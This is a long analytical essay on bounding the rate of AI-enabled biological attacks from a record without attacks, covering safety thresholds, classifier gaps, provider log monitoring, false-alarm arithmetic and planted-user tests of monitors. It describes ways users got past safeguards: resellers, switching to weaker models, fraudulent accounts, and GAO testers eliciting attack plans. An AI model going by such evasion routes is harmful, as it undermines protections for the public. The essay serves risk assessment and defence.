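Suppose that from one model generation to the next, twice as many would-be attackers use the model, each attempt that gets past the safeguards is three times as likely to succeed, and the safeguards let through half as large a share of attempts. The rate of successful attacks then triples (2 × 3 × ½ = 3). If the share let through instead drops to a tenth of what it was, the rate falls by 40 percent. Nobody has measured any of these factors for real attackers.

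### Three ways to count the same two years

Suppose people used three generations of models for 12, 6 and 6 months, and no AI-enabled attack occurred in that time. Pooling all the data gives two years without an attack, so the upper limit is 3/2, or 1.5 attacks a year. Using only the data on the newest generation gives half a year, so the limit rises to 3/0.5, or 6 a year.

Most people would want something in between, since the older models surely tell us a little. Suppose each generation triples the attack rate, as in the first calculation above, so that the rates are in the ratio 1:3:9. If the newest generation's rate is λ, the expected number of attacks over the whole period is

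λ × (1 × 1/9 + 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.78λ.

Setting this equal to 3 gives a limit of about 3.9 attacks a year. In effect, the 24 months count as a little over nine months of experience with the newest generation.

The answer changes with the assumed ratio:

| Assumed rates, oldest to newest | What could produce them | Effective years | Upper limit for the newest, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:3:1 | Safeguards improve much faster than capability | 11 | 0.27 |
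| 1:1:1 | Nothing changes, or the changes cancel out | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1:2:4 | Only the number of users changes, doubling each time | 1 | 3.0 |
| 1:3:9 | The example above | 0.78 | 3.9 |
| 1:10:100 | Each generation removes a major obstacle | 0.56 | 5.4 |
| 0:0:1 | The older models were no help at all | 0.5 | 6.0 |

The limits differ by a factor of 22, although every row uses the same data. The data can't show which row is right, because two years without an attack are almost certain under any of these ratios if the rates are low enough. An analyst who wants to defend the limit of 3.9 therefore needs other evidence for the 1:3:9 ratio.

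### Discounting old data

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they want to use an earlier trial to interpret a new one. One of their tools is the power prior, which reduces the influence of the old data by raising their likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1. The old data count in full at α = 1 and not at all at α = 0. The analyst then adds the new data at full weight.

For a record without attacks, raising the likelihood exp(−λT) to the power α gives exp(−αλT), so each old year counts as α years. In the example, assuming the ratio 1:3:9 is the same judgement as setting α = 1/9 for the oldest generation and α = 1/3 for the middle one.

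Analysts sometimes set α according to how well the old and new results agree. Here they agree perfectly because neither period had an attack, but agreement between two short quiet periods is very weak evidence that nothing has changed, and so a weak reason to pool all the data. Suppose the newest generation had tripled the rate from one attack in ten years to three in ten. The chance of six months without an attack would still be 86 percent, compared with 95 percent at the old rate.

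A power prior also gives an old year at most the weight of a new one. If safeguards have improved so much that the newest models are the least dangerous, as in the 9:3:1 row, an old year should get more weight than a new one, and no discount can do that.

Models improve often enough that it may be more realistic to let the rate grow smoothly. If it doubles every D years, then T years without an attack are worth

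(D / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/D))

years at today's rate. However long the quiet period lasts, this never exceeds D / ln 2, or about 1.44 times the doubling time. If the attack rate doubled every year, the four years since late 2022 would count as 1.35 years, and the limit on today's rate would be 2.2 attacks a year. Watching for longer would hardly lower it, because each additional year arrives with a higher rate and the early years shrink towards nothing. The limit could never fall below about 2.1 a year. So under steady growth, waiting doesn't produce the reassurance that it does under a constant rate.

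### How long anyone has watched the stronger models

Developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. The dates when they acted on these thresholds give a rough idea of how much of the quiet record covers models that might be able to help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Its earlier models had been under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. ASL-3 added stronger protection against theft of the model and classifiers, which are automated filters that read the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful content. Anthropic took these steps as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training develop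 weapons, though it had not determined that the model needed the added protection. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had concluded only a few months earlier that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need it.

In July 2025, OpenAI also took a precautionary approach with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, which under its policy means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this.

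Anthropic now uses two thresholds for these weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines them roughly as follows:

- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
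- CB-2 concerns new weapons, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if it can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could then do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It treated the underlying model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2. In September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2 either, and it treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. MCNAIR, which reviewed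 the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 from outside the company, noted that Anthropic's conclusion about that model depended on tests that take a lot of human work. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May.

No AI-enabled mass-casualty attack is publicly known, so the table applies the rule of three to the time between each step and December 2026.

| Starting point | What the developer believed | Exposure | Upper limit, attacks per year |
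|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help to novices with known weapons could not be ruled out | About 19 months | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | The same, in OpenAI's terms | About 17 months | 2.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Significant help to well-resourced attackers, without safeguards | About 6 months | 6 |
| First model above CB-2 | Anthropic has not announced one | None | No limit |

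Even these figures rest on a generous estimate of exposure. Since the 2025 decisions were precautions, the models may not have been above the threshold, in which case the relevant exposure began later. For the first two months after June 2026, the public version of Anthropic's strongest model also refused almost every biology question. Counting from August, when the company loosened those blocks, gives four months of exposure and a limit of nine attacks a year.

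Anthropic released a stronger model and stronger safeguards on the same day in May 2025, so the absence of attacks since then is hard to interpret. The model may have been less helpful than feared, the safeguard classifiers may have worked, or nobody with the means to carry out an attack may have tried. Anthropic later said that its 2025 models were "well below" the level of concern, but this does not settle the question because the statement was about help to sophisticated users rather than novices.

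The thresholds have also changed. Anthropic (2026) revised the one for novel weapons in May, saying that the new version would better track the threat it was worried about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) contrasts the old wording, which covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, with the new one, which covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. A month after the revision, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, so the model might have crossed the old threshold on a plain reading. The change may be justified, since "significantly help" is vague enough to cover a good search engine. But someone counting the months "above the novel-weapons threshold" could get six under the old wording and none under the new one.

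### Why the inference runs from strong models to weak ones

Records of different models are not equally useful. Suppose that the same people use two models with the same safeguards, and that the stronger model can do everything the weaker one can. The weaker model's attack rate should then be no higher than the stronger one's:

λ(weak) ≤ λ(strong).

Two years without an attack using the stronger model limit its rate to 1.5 attacks a year, and the weaker model's rate must also be below that. The same record for the weaker model doesn't limit the stronger model's rate unless an analyst assumes a maximum for how much more dangerous the stronger model is. If it is assumed to be at most nine times as dangerous, the limit on its rate is 13.5 attacks a year, which is too high to be of much use.

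Although the absence of attacks using weak models is weak evidence about stronger ones, an attack that a weak model had clearly helped someone carry out would be evidence of danger from every stronger model with similar safeguards and users.

This asymmetry is unfortunate for developers, because they have the longest records for their weakest models but need to make decisions about their strongest. A company about to release a new model has no record of its use.

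The condition about equal safeguards and use is also hard to meet. In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the smaller Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Because Opus 4, the stronger model, had stronger safeguards, a year without attacks involving it doesn't strictly imply anything about Sonnet 4. Attackers may prefer the weaker model because it has weaker safeguards. The researcher who planned the bird flu experiments in Anthropic's threat report ended up using Sonnet 4 and another weak model because classifiers guarded the better ones.

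Even two versions of one model can be impossible to rank by risk when neither has been linked to an attack. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable has more safeguards and is available for general use. A quiet period for Fable could reflect its filters, while one for Mythos could reflect limits on who could use it. Inferring safety from a quiet record fails most clearly for open-weight models, which may later reach the same abilities without any filters that their developer can enforce.

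### Reasons to give the old record more weight

People who think all this discounts the past too heavily have three decent arguments. The one about safeguards has the most direct evidence.

If safeguards improve faster than capability, new models could be safer than old ones, and the old record would overstate the current risk. The bird flu case gives this some support, since Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave that researcher much less help than its best models would have. But to match the 9:3:1 row in the earlier table, with the same growth in users and capability as before, each generation's safeguards would have to stop 17 of every 18 attempts that previously got through. That would be hard, though not obviously impossible, since early chatbots had fairly weak protection.

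Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The same setting disabled both blocking and logging, so misuse would have been harder to detect as well as less likely to be blocked. In February 2026, during this gap, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk as very low. It has since revised that rating to low. Anyone outside the company who assumed that ASL-3 covered all use during those eleven months would have been wrong.

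Anthropic later used another model to search the conversations, and its staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that had not come from its own teams or from deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. This is a small, mildly reassuring piece of evidence about what happens without filters. But even if the search missed nothing, finding no attackers among 50,000 people is consistent with a rate of one in 17,000, which would mean 30,000 attackers among 500 million users. The contractors also weren't a random sample of the public, which weakens the comparison further.

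One company's safeguards also do little to prevent misuse of another company's models, and an attacker needs only one model that is capable enough and poorly protected. A year-to-year comparison of safeguards should therefore look at the developer with the weakest safeguards among those whose models are capable enough. Improvements at Anthropic or OpenAI don't show that safeguards improved there.

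The next argument is that attackers adopt new technology slowly. Binder's data give this some support in biology, since recent attackers have kept to toxins despite years of progress in biotechnology. But Anthropic notes that terrorist groups rapidly adopted encrypted messaging, cryptocurrency and social media. Those are poor comparisons for laboratory work, because a group can start using an encrypted app in an afternoon and it works the first time. Still, asking a chatbot a question is just as easy, and extremists already do it when they plan conventional attacks.

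Slow adoption would delay any attacks, which would be good news for the next year or two, but it also makes the quiet record less informative. If attackers typically take a year to start seriously using a new model, we would learn almost nothing about how dangerous it is from the first year after its release. Only seven of the 19 months since Opus 4 would then count as evidence, and the upper limit would rise from 1.9 attacks a year to about 5.

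The argument from physical obstacles is strong because it limits how far the ratio between generations can rise. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a workable plan. Suppose that novices have a 20 percent chance of producing a sound plan and a 1 percent chance of carrying it out. Better advice from AI could raise the first figure to 100 percent at most, so it could multiply the overall chance of success by no more than five. If novices could already produce a sound plan 80 percent of the time, better advice could raise their chance of success by at most a quarter. In either case, ratios like 1:10:100 would be impossible unless AI also helped with the physical work or encouraged many more people to try.

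The central question is whether AI helps with the physical work. Anthropic reports that within a year Claude went from below to comfortably above expert level on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, a skill close to the practical knowledge that novices lack. In 2024 the company also ran a laboratory trial in which eight people followed basic protocols, and it found no sign that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, so tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many experts believe, though the trial was too small and its tasks too simple to settle that. Some material obstacles are also shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI, as synthetic DNA gets cheaper and laboratory kits become more standardised. These changes are probably slower than the changes in the models, but they also make the years before 2025 a poorer guide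 to the years after.

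## What providers' logs reveal and what their silence means

Attacks are too rare for anyone to learn much by counting them. Requests for help with an attack should be more common and come earlier. AI providers can look for such requests in their logs, which record each request, the model's answer and the account used. Anthropic and OpenAI have both found worrying requests about biology this way, but neither has published a case in which the user went on to carry out a mass-casualty attack.

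### Five cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), contains the most detailed public account. Its five biological cases all involved working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withholds their names and institutions because publishing them could put the scientists at risk.

| What the user was working on | What Anthropic's biological classifier did |
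|---|---|
| A grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous | Blocked the requests |
| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones |
| A grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | Let the requests through |
| A catalogue of venom molecules, and software to design new ones | Let most of the work through, by design |
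| Redesigned toxins, and progress reports about them | Let most of the work through, by design |

Anthropic built the classifier to stop novices from learning to make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The venom and toxin projects involved new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons, and a filter that stopped them would also stop a lot of drug research. The poxvirus application was about weakening a virus, so Claude helped a user draft the whole document in about an hour, although the same knowledge could also help someone strengthen one. Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for evading its regional restrictions, which applied whatever they were studying. If the company had looked only at blocked requests, it would have missed three of the five cases.

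The chikungunya case began with a blocked request in May 2026. Civilian scientists appeared to be behind the application, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated even though the classifier had stopped every exchange. It found a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform sent their questions through a "zero data retention" service, under which nobody stores the content of the conversations. Much of what Anthropic learned seems to have come from the platform's developers, who also used Claude outside that service for their own programming.

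Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform again from new subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists kept using Claude through the service that stored nothing. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results. So when Anthropic says it "disrupted" an operation, the disruption may have been brief.

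These cases are a poor basis for estimating how common such misuse is. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and says they are not typical. Its 30-day search, which found about 35 research efforts, covered only adversarial state institutions, so it can't be used to estimate how many lone individuals or terrorist groups ask Claude for help. All five cases also involved trained scientists, whereas the classifier is mainly meant to stop novices.

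Anthropic found no concrete instance of a scientist using Claude for an openly harmful purpose, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* (2026). In each case, it suspected that the user was linked to the government or military of a restricted country, or was deliberately concealing their location and identity. Koblentz's doubts about linking the cases to a weapons programme still apply.

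Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's reading of these conversations without the transcripts. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media user who complained that the media repeat claims from Anthropic that nobody can verify. An anonymous post is weak support, but the complaint is reasonable, partly because the cases support policies that Anthropic already favours, such as restricting advanced biology to approved users.

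The five cases provide evidence of use, which tests before release can't. Anthropic wrote that such tests "provide evidence of capability" but cannot show that anyone would use the capability to develop weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* applies this remark to the five cases. The cases show that scientists doing potentially dangerous research want American models enough to evade restrictions, and that some of them get help.

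### Hundreds of users at OpenAI

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. The Journal relied on current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and weapons researchers (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Experts who later reviewed the conversations thought some of the answers were "deadly accurate", and the instructions were reportedly simple enough for a high school student. OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the police.

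According to Digi24, the requests followed an update to ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. In early 2026 some users also asked about spreading infectious agents, and one wanted to make measles resistant to the vaccine. No US law required OpenAI to report any of this.

OpenAI replied that most of the requests concerned poisons. It said it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It also said it refers users to law enforcement when it thinks they pose a credible, real-world danger. If OpenAI followed that rule, it must have decided that none of these users posed such a danger.

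That judgement could be correct. People ask about poisons because they are writing a novel, worrying about a pet or testing what the chatbot will say, and even a real poisoner usually has one victim in mind. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models, so even the accurate answers may have given little uplift. But a ban gives OpenAI no way to find out whether its judgement was right, since the person can go elsewhere. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, OpenAI had already banned the attacker's account.

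It is also hard to turn "hundreds" into a rate. Pearl describes the requests as coming in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder reports in *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* that they have come since that summer, which would be about a year. The figure includes only users whom OpenAI noticed. Suppose there were 300 of them and none later attempted an attack. By the rule of three, up to 1 percent of such people could still be future attackers, or three people in a group of that size. Nobody has published a follow-up that would show whether any of these users attempted an attack.

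The Decoder adds that employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, yet OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would hinder health researchers. OpenAI may have been putting its customers before safety, but any company that monitors a very large number of harmless conversations has to limit its false alarms somehow.

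### Why most alarms are false

ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion requests a day, according to Digi24. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 of those requests are truly dangerous, that an automated filter flags 95 percent of the dangerous ones, and that it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Then each day the filter produces

100 × 0.95 = 95 true flags

2,500,000,000 × 0.001 = 2,500,000 false flags.

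Only about one flag in 26,000 is correct, because only one request in 25 million is dangerous. This is true even though a flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 950 (0.95/0.001). At one minute per flag, OpenAI would need about 5,200 people working eight hours a day to read them all.

A more sensitive filter would hardly help, because catching all 100 dangerous requests would add only five true flags to the 2.5 million false ones. For half of all flags to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 26 million.

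The company could add a second, slower check, such as a stronger model that rereads every flagged request. If the second check wrongly passed on one harmless request in 1,000 to staff, and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, only 2,500 false flags would remain each day. But the two would probably make similar mistakes. If one wrongly flags a virology student's question, the other often will too. If the second check passed on one in ten of the false flags, staff would still have 250,000 to read each day.

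The company could instead make the first filter stricter about what it flags. Suppose this cut false alarms to one in a million but also cut sensitivity to 40 percent. A modest team could read the resulting 2,500 false flags and 40 true ones, but the filter would miss the other 60 dangerous requests. A provider with billions of requests therefore has a practical reason to accept low sensitivity, and the lower the sensitivity, the less anyone can infer from finding nothing.

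Frequent false alarms can also lead staff to ignore real ones. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the cybersecurity of American weapons systems. In one test the intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but it was "always 'red'", as WRAL quotes the auditors. Warnings were so common that operators had stopped reacting, according to The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018). If an AI provider's filter flagged 95 percent of dangerous requests but tired staff recognised only 20 percent of those, the provider would find 19 percent of all dangerous requests.

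### Reviewing whole accounts

Someone planning an attack would probably ask more than one question, so a company can look for accounts with several flagged requests rather than judging each request separately.

Suppose that the same 2.5 billion daily requests come from 500 million users, who each send 150 a month. The 100 dangerous requests a day add up to 3,000 a month, sent by 300 people who make ten each. If the company reviews every account with at least five flags in a month, it would review almost all of the 300 dangerous users and, if false alarms fell on everyone at random, only about 260 harmless ones.

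Some users trigger more false alarms than others, however. If 500,000 of the users study or work in biology and the filter wrongly flags 5 percent of their requests, about 87 percent of those biology users would have five or more flags in a month.

| What staff review | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests, in one day | 95 | 2,500,000 | 1 in 26,000 |
| Accounts, in one month, if false alarms are random | 300 | 260 | About half |
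| Accounts, in one month, if biologists trigger many of them | 300 | 437,000 | 1 in 1,500 |

Even in the last row, reviewing accounts is much better than reviewing single requests. Staff who open an account can also see whether the questions fit a university course, whether they progress from theory to buying materials, and whether the user has tried to hide who they are. In the chikungunya case, the institution and the content together led Anthropic to investigate.

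In one of Anthropic's fraud cases, a studio based in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personalities on its dating apps, and they talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, so the deception was visible only to someone who looked at the whole operation.

All of this assumes that each account belongs to one person. The account behind the poxvirus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic also found that Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Those customers thought they were talking to Kimi. An investigator who found a suspect's Kimi conversations might never think to ask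 Anthropic about them, and Anthropic would see the suspect's questions mixed with other customers' questions.

Even a complete record of one person's requests may not reveal intent. Members of Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, and then used them in an attack. Pearl retells this to argue that a book would have served them just as well, but it also shows that a question can look too innocent for any sensible filter to flag.

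In biology, people who ask a model for help may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The toxin researcher in the September report gave a clearer sign that something might be wrong by telling Claude to describe certain proteins vaguely in progress reports. But scientists also keep descriptions vague to protect unpublished results from competitors.

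Anthropic argues that users who openly state a harmful purpose are often less sophisticated. Account review should therefore work best against careless novices and worst against trained people with a plausible reason for their questions. If staff found only the careless users in their logs, the whole threat would look amateurish.

The company's answer is to offer its strongest biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, and to store enough data to investigate misuse. This would exclude many people who cannot show a legitimate reason for their work. But it would not establish users' intent, since the government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would probably have qualified.

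### Five explanations of a silent log

A provider's logs are silent if the provider has found nobody in them who appears to be preparing an attack. Anthropic's September report comes close to an example, since none of its biological cases involved Claude Fable or the Mythos models, the company's strongest. This could mean that nobody tried to misuse them, that the safeguards deterred people, that Anthropic missed the attempts, that people used other models, or that Anthropic found cases and left them out of the report. More than one of these could be true.

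The simplest explanation for logs that show no attempts is that there were none. Few people have ever tried to use biological weapons, and Anthropic's strongest models had been available for only a few months, with most biology blocked for much of that time. The best evidence for this explanation would come from outside the logs. If police examined the devices of many arrested plotters over several years and almost never found a biological question to a chatbot, then the lack of attempts in the logs would probably mean that few people were asking.

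If a provider's logs contain no dangerous questions, people may have had no interest in asking them, or they may have been deterred because they expected a refusal or a visit from the police. A change in safeguards could help distinguish the two explanations. If a company visibly weakened its filters, people who had been deterred might return, while those with no interest would stay away. Nobody should weaken protection against mass-casualty weapons just to find out, but companies sometimes change their filters for other reasons, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's filters in August. That change is a poor test, however, because dual-use work such as virology remained blocked. Researchers could also ask former members of violent groups why they never used a particular tool.

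If a provider missed real cases, it may still have the conversations. It can search them again with a better model, as Anthropic did with its contractors' conversations. It can also check whether it had flagged people who were later arrested. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* says an investigator told the New York Times that the doctor accused in the Indian ricin plot had used ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches for guidance. OpenAI and Google could check whether they had flagged him before his arrest. One case wouldn't establish much, but a few dozen would give a rough estimate of how often providers notice such users. Neither method works if the conversations weren't stored.

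The explanation with the most direct support is that people use other models. The reseller in the chikungunya case used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and the bird flu researcher moved to weaker versions of Claude. Silence in the logs of the company with the strictest safeguards may partly reflect activity at other companies, or on open-weight models, where no provider keeps a log. Companies could measure some of this by comparing the users they refuse, to see whether people blocked by one company regularly appear at another soon afterwards rather than giving up. Such comparisons would need privacy rules and would miss anyone who changed identity between companies.

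Providers may know of cases that the public does not. The requests to ChatGPT became public about a year after they began, through a newspaper's sources. OpenAI does publish reports on misuse, such as *Disrupting malicious uses of AI tech and tariffs* (2026), which describes accounts, probably in China, that produced comments and cartoons criticising American technology policy. Biological cases are more sensitive, because a detailed report could help others attempt the same thing or accuse someone innocent. Anthropic believes its September report was the first in which a private company published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons.

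The physician Céline Gounder (2026) points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily and argues, in *Anthropic report*, that there are no legal guardrails against this kind of misuse. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 would change part of that by requiring developers of advanced models to report biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to DonanımHaber's *Wall Street Journal*, a Turkish article on the Journal's investigation. Reports to a government department need not become public, but an official could at least say how many there were, as could an auditor with access to a company's internal case files.

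A short calculation shows why missed cases matter. Suppose an analyst compares the hypothesis that three people sought help with an attack from one provider's models in a year with the hypothesis that nobody did. Let d be the chance that the provider notices any one attempt. If nobody tried, the log is certain to record no attempts. If three people did, the chance that it records none is (1 − d)³, which is also the likelihood ratio of three attempts to none. The table starts from even odds.

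| Detection sensitivity, d | Likelihood ratio for a silent log | Probability that three people tried |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.51 | 34% |
| 50% | 0.125 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.001 | 0.1% |

A provider's silence almost rules out three attempts if it has a 90 percent chance of noticing each one, but it is weak evidence if that chance is 20 percent. Anthropic's biological classifiers and logging were off on its contractors' platforms for eleven months, and its chance of noticing an attempt there during that period was close to zero until it searched the conversations afterwards. The calculation also assumes that the provider's chances of noticing each attempt are independent. If all three people used the same method of concealment, the provider might well miss all of them or none.

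### Testing the monitors with planted conversations

A company could measure d directly by having testers pose as dangerous users for several weeks, from ordinary accounts, without telling the staff who monitor the logs. It would then count how many testers the staff noticed and record how long that took. Unlike a staged attack, a staged conversation can be harmless if the testers never act on the answers and the company keeps the transcripts secure.

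A useful test needs only about 30 planted users. If staff noticed all of 29, the company could be 95 percent confident that it detects at least 90 percent of users of that kind. If they noticed 20 out of 30, the best estimate would be 67 percent, and the true figure could plausibly be between 47 and 83 percent. The test should continue past the automated flag until a person makes the right decision, because staff may ignore the flag. The testers should also plant some innocent users who ask similar questions. Otherwise the company could get a perfect score by banning everyone who asks such questions.

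GAO has run something close to the first half of such a test. In spring 2026, its investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained information from each that could help someone plan an attack. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO acknowledged that the results captured one point in time, came from too few trials to be statistically significant and could not be used to compare the platforms.

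None of the scenarios was biological, and GAO was studying what the chatbots would provide, not whether the companies would notice. But the companies' reactions are of some interest because FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers did not know about the tests. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

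If only the suspension counts as detection, the companies noticed one of the four tests. With so few trials, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 1 to 81 percent. Staff may also have noticed tests without acting on them, which an outside tester cannot see. Measuring sensitivity properly would require the companies to open their internal records after the test. They have a reason to cooperate. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic wrote to GAO asking for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards.

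Real attackers may be quieter, more patient or better at sounding like scientists than the testers in planted tests, and running more trials won't fix this weakness. A company could reduce it by basing some of the planted users on real cases, such as the five in Anthropic's report, and by publishing separate results for novices and experts. A single average could hide a large gap between the two groups if staff notice nearly every careless novice but hardly any careful experts.

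Finding a weakness doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it, either. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sends covert testers through airport screening, and in 2015 it set up a process for dealing with the vulnerabilities they found. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts* reports that the process had not yet resolved any of them when the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed it.

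The results also go out of date. After GAO's test, OpenAI took the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, reran them on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, and said that the newer model generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. GAO's report did not include an independent check of this claim. Even if OpenAI is right, a model that refuses more often does not necessarily make staff better at noticing who is asking. The company would have to repeat the planted tests whenever it changed its models, its filters or the team that reads the flags.

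## How long preparation can go unnoticed

A provider that spots a dangerous user may be seeing only the start of a project that takes years. The detection lag is the time from the start of preparation until someone outside the plot recognises it. During that time, the public record looks the same as it would if nobody were planning an attack. For an AI-enabled attack, the relevant lag runs from the plotter's first request to a chatbot until officials recognise the attack. They then need more time to discover that a chatbot was involved.

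### From the first question to the last discovery

| Stage | Who could notice | Trace with the AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The provider, friends, online contacts | The conversation, if the provider stores it |
| Acquisition | Suppliers, customs, intelligence services | None, unless the plotter asks about buying |
| Production | Neighbours, colleagues, police | None, unless the plotter asks for help with a problem |
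| Release | Witnesses, air sensors | None |
| First illness | Patients, doctors, laboratories | None |
| Recognition as deliberate | Health investigators, police | None |
| Discovery of the AI's part | Police with the suspect's devices | The old conversation, if it still exists |

If a plotter asks an AI all his questions in one weekend and never returns, the AI provider will have nothing new to find for the rest of the project, and other people will have to notice the plot. In 2018 German police stopped a ricin plot in Cologne after the CIA passed on a tip about a large online order of castor seeds, according to *Bioweapon.AI*, an online history of biological weapons. Suppliers can help detect a plot when a material has few innocent bulk buyers. They are much less likely to notice a plotter who buys ordinary laboratory equipment, or who already works in a laboratory and can take what he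 needs. Even releasing a biological agent does not always expose a plot. After years of preparation, Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 and caused no casualties that might have revealed the attack.

### What a lag does to a quiet record

Suppose that plots begin at a steady rate of λ a month from the day a model comes out, and that each one eventually comes to light. A plot that begins s months into a record of T months enters the count only if its lag is shorter than T − s. If F(u) is the probability that a lag lasts at most u months, the expected number of plots in the count is

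λ × ∫ F(u) du, taken from u = 0 to u = T.

The integral is the effective exposure, which is how many months of lag-free watching the record is worth. If lags follow an exponential distribution with mean m, then F(u) = 1 − exp(−u/m), and the effective exposure is

T − m(1 − exp(−T/m)).

With a mean lag of 24 months and a record of 18 months, this gives

18 − 24 × (1 − exp(−0.75)) = 5.3 months.

Under the rule of three, 18 months without a case would normally put the upper limit on the rate at two attacks a year. With this lag, the 18 months are equivalent to only 5.3 months of observation, and the limit rises to about 6.7 attacks a year. If half of all plots also never came to light, the 5.3 months would shrink to 2.7.

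The table gives the effective exposure in months for other lags and records. Six months is roughly how long Anthropic's Mythos 5 has been out, and 48 months is roughly the time since late 2022.

| Mean lag | 6-month record | 18-month record | 48-month record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.0 | 17.0 | 47.0 |
| 6 months | 2.2 | 12.3 | 42.0 |
| 12 months | 1.3 | 8.7 | 36.2 |
| 24 months | 0.7 | 5.3 | 27.2 |

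If the mean lag is m months, a long record loses about m months, which may not matter much. A record of T months, much shorter than the lag, is worth only about T²/2m months, so halving its length cuts its value to a quarter. With a mean lag of two years, six months without a known attack using the newest models count as only three weeks of evidence. They limit the rate to 52 attacks a year, which is too high a limit to be useful.

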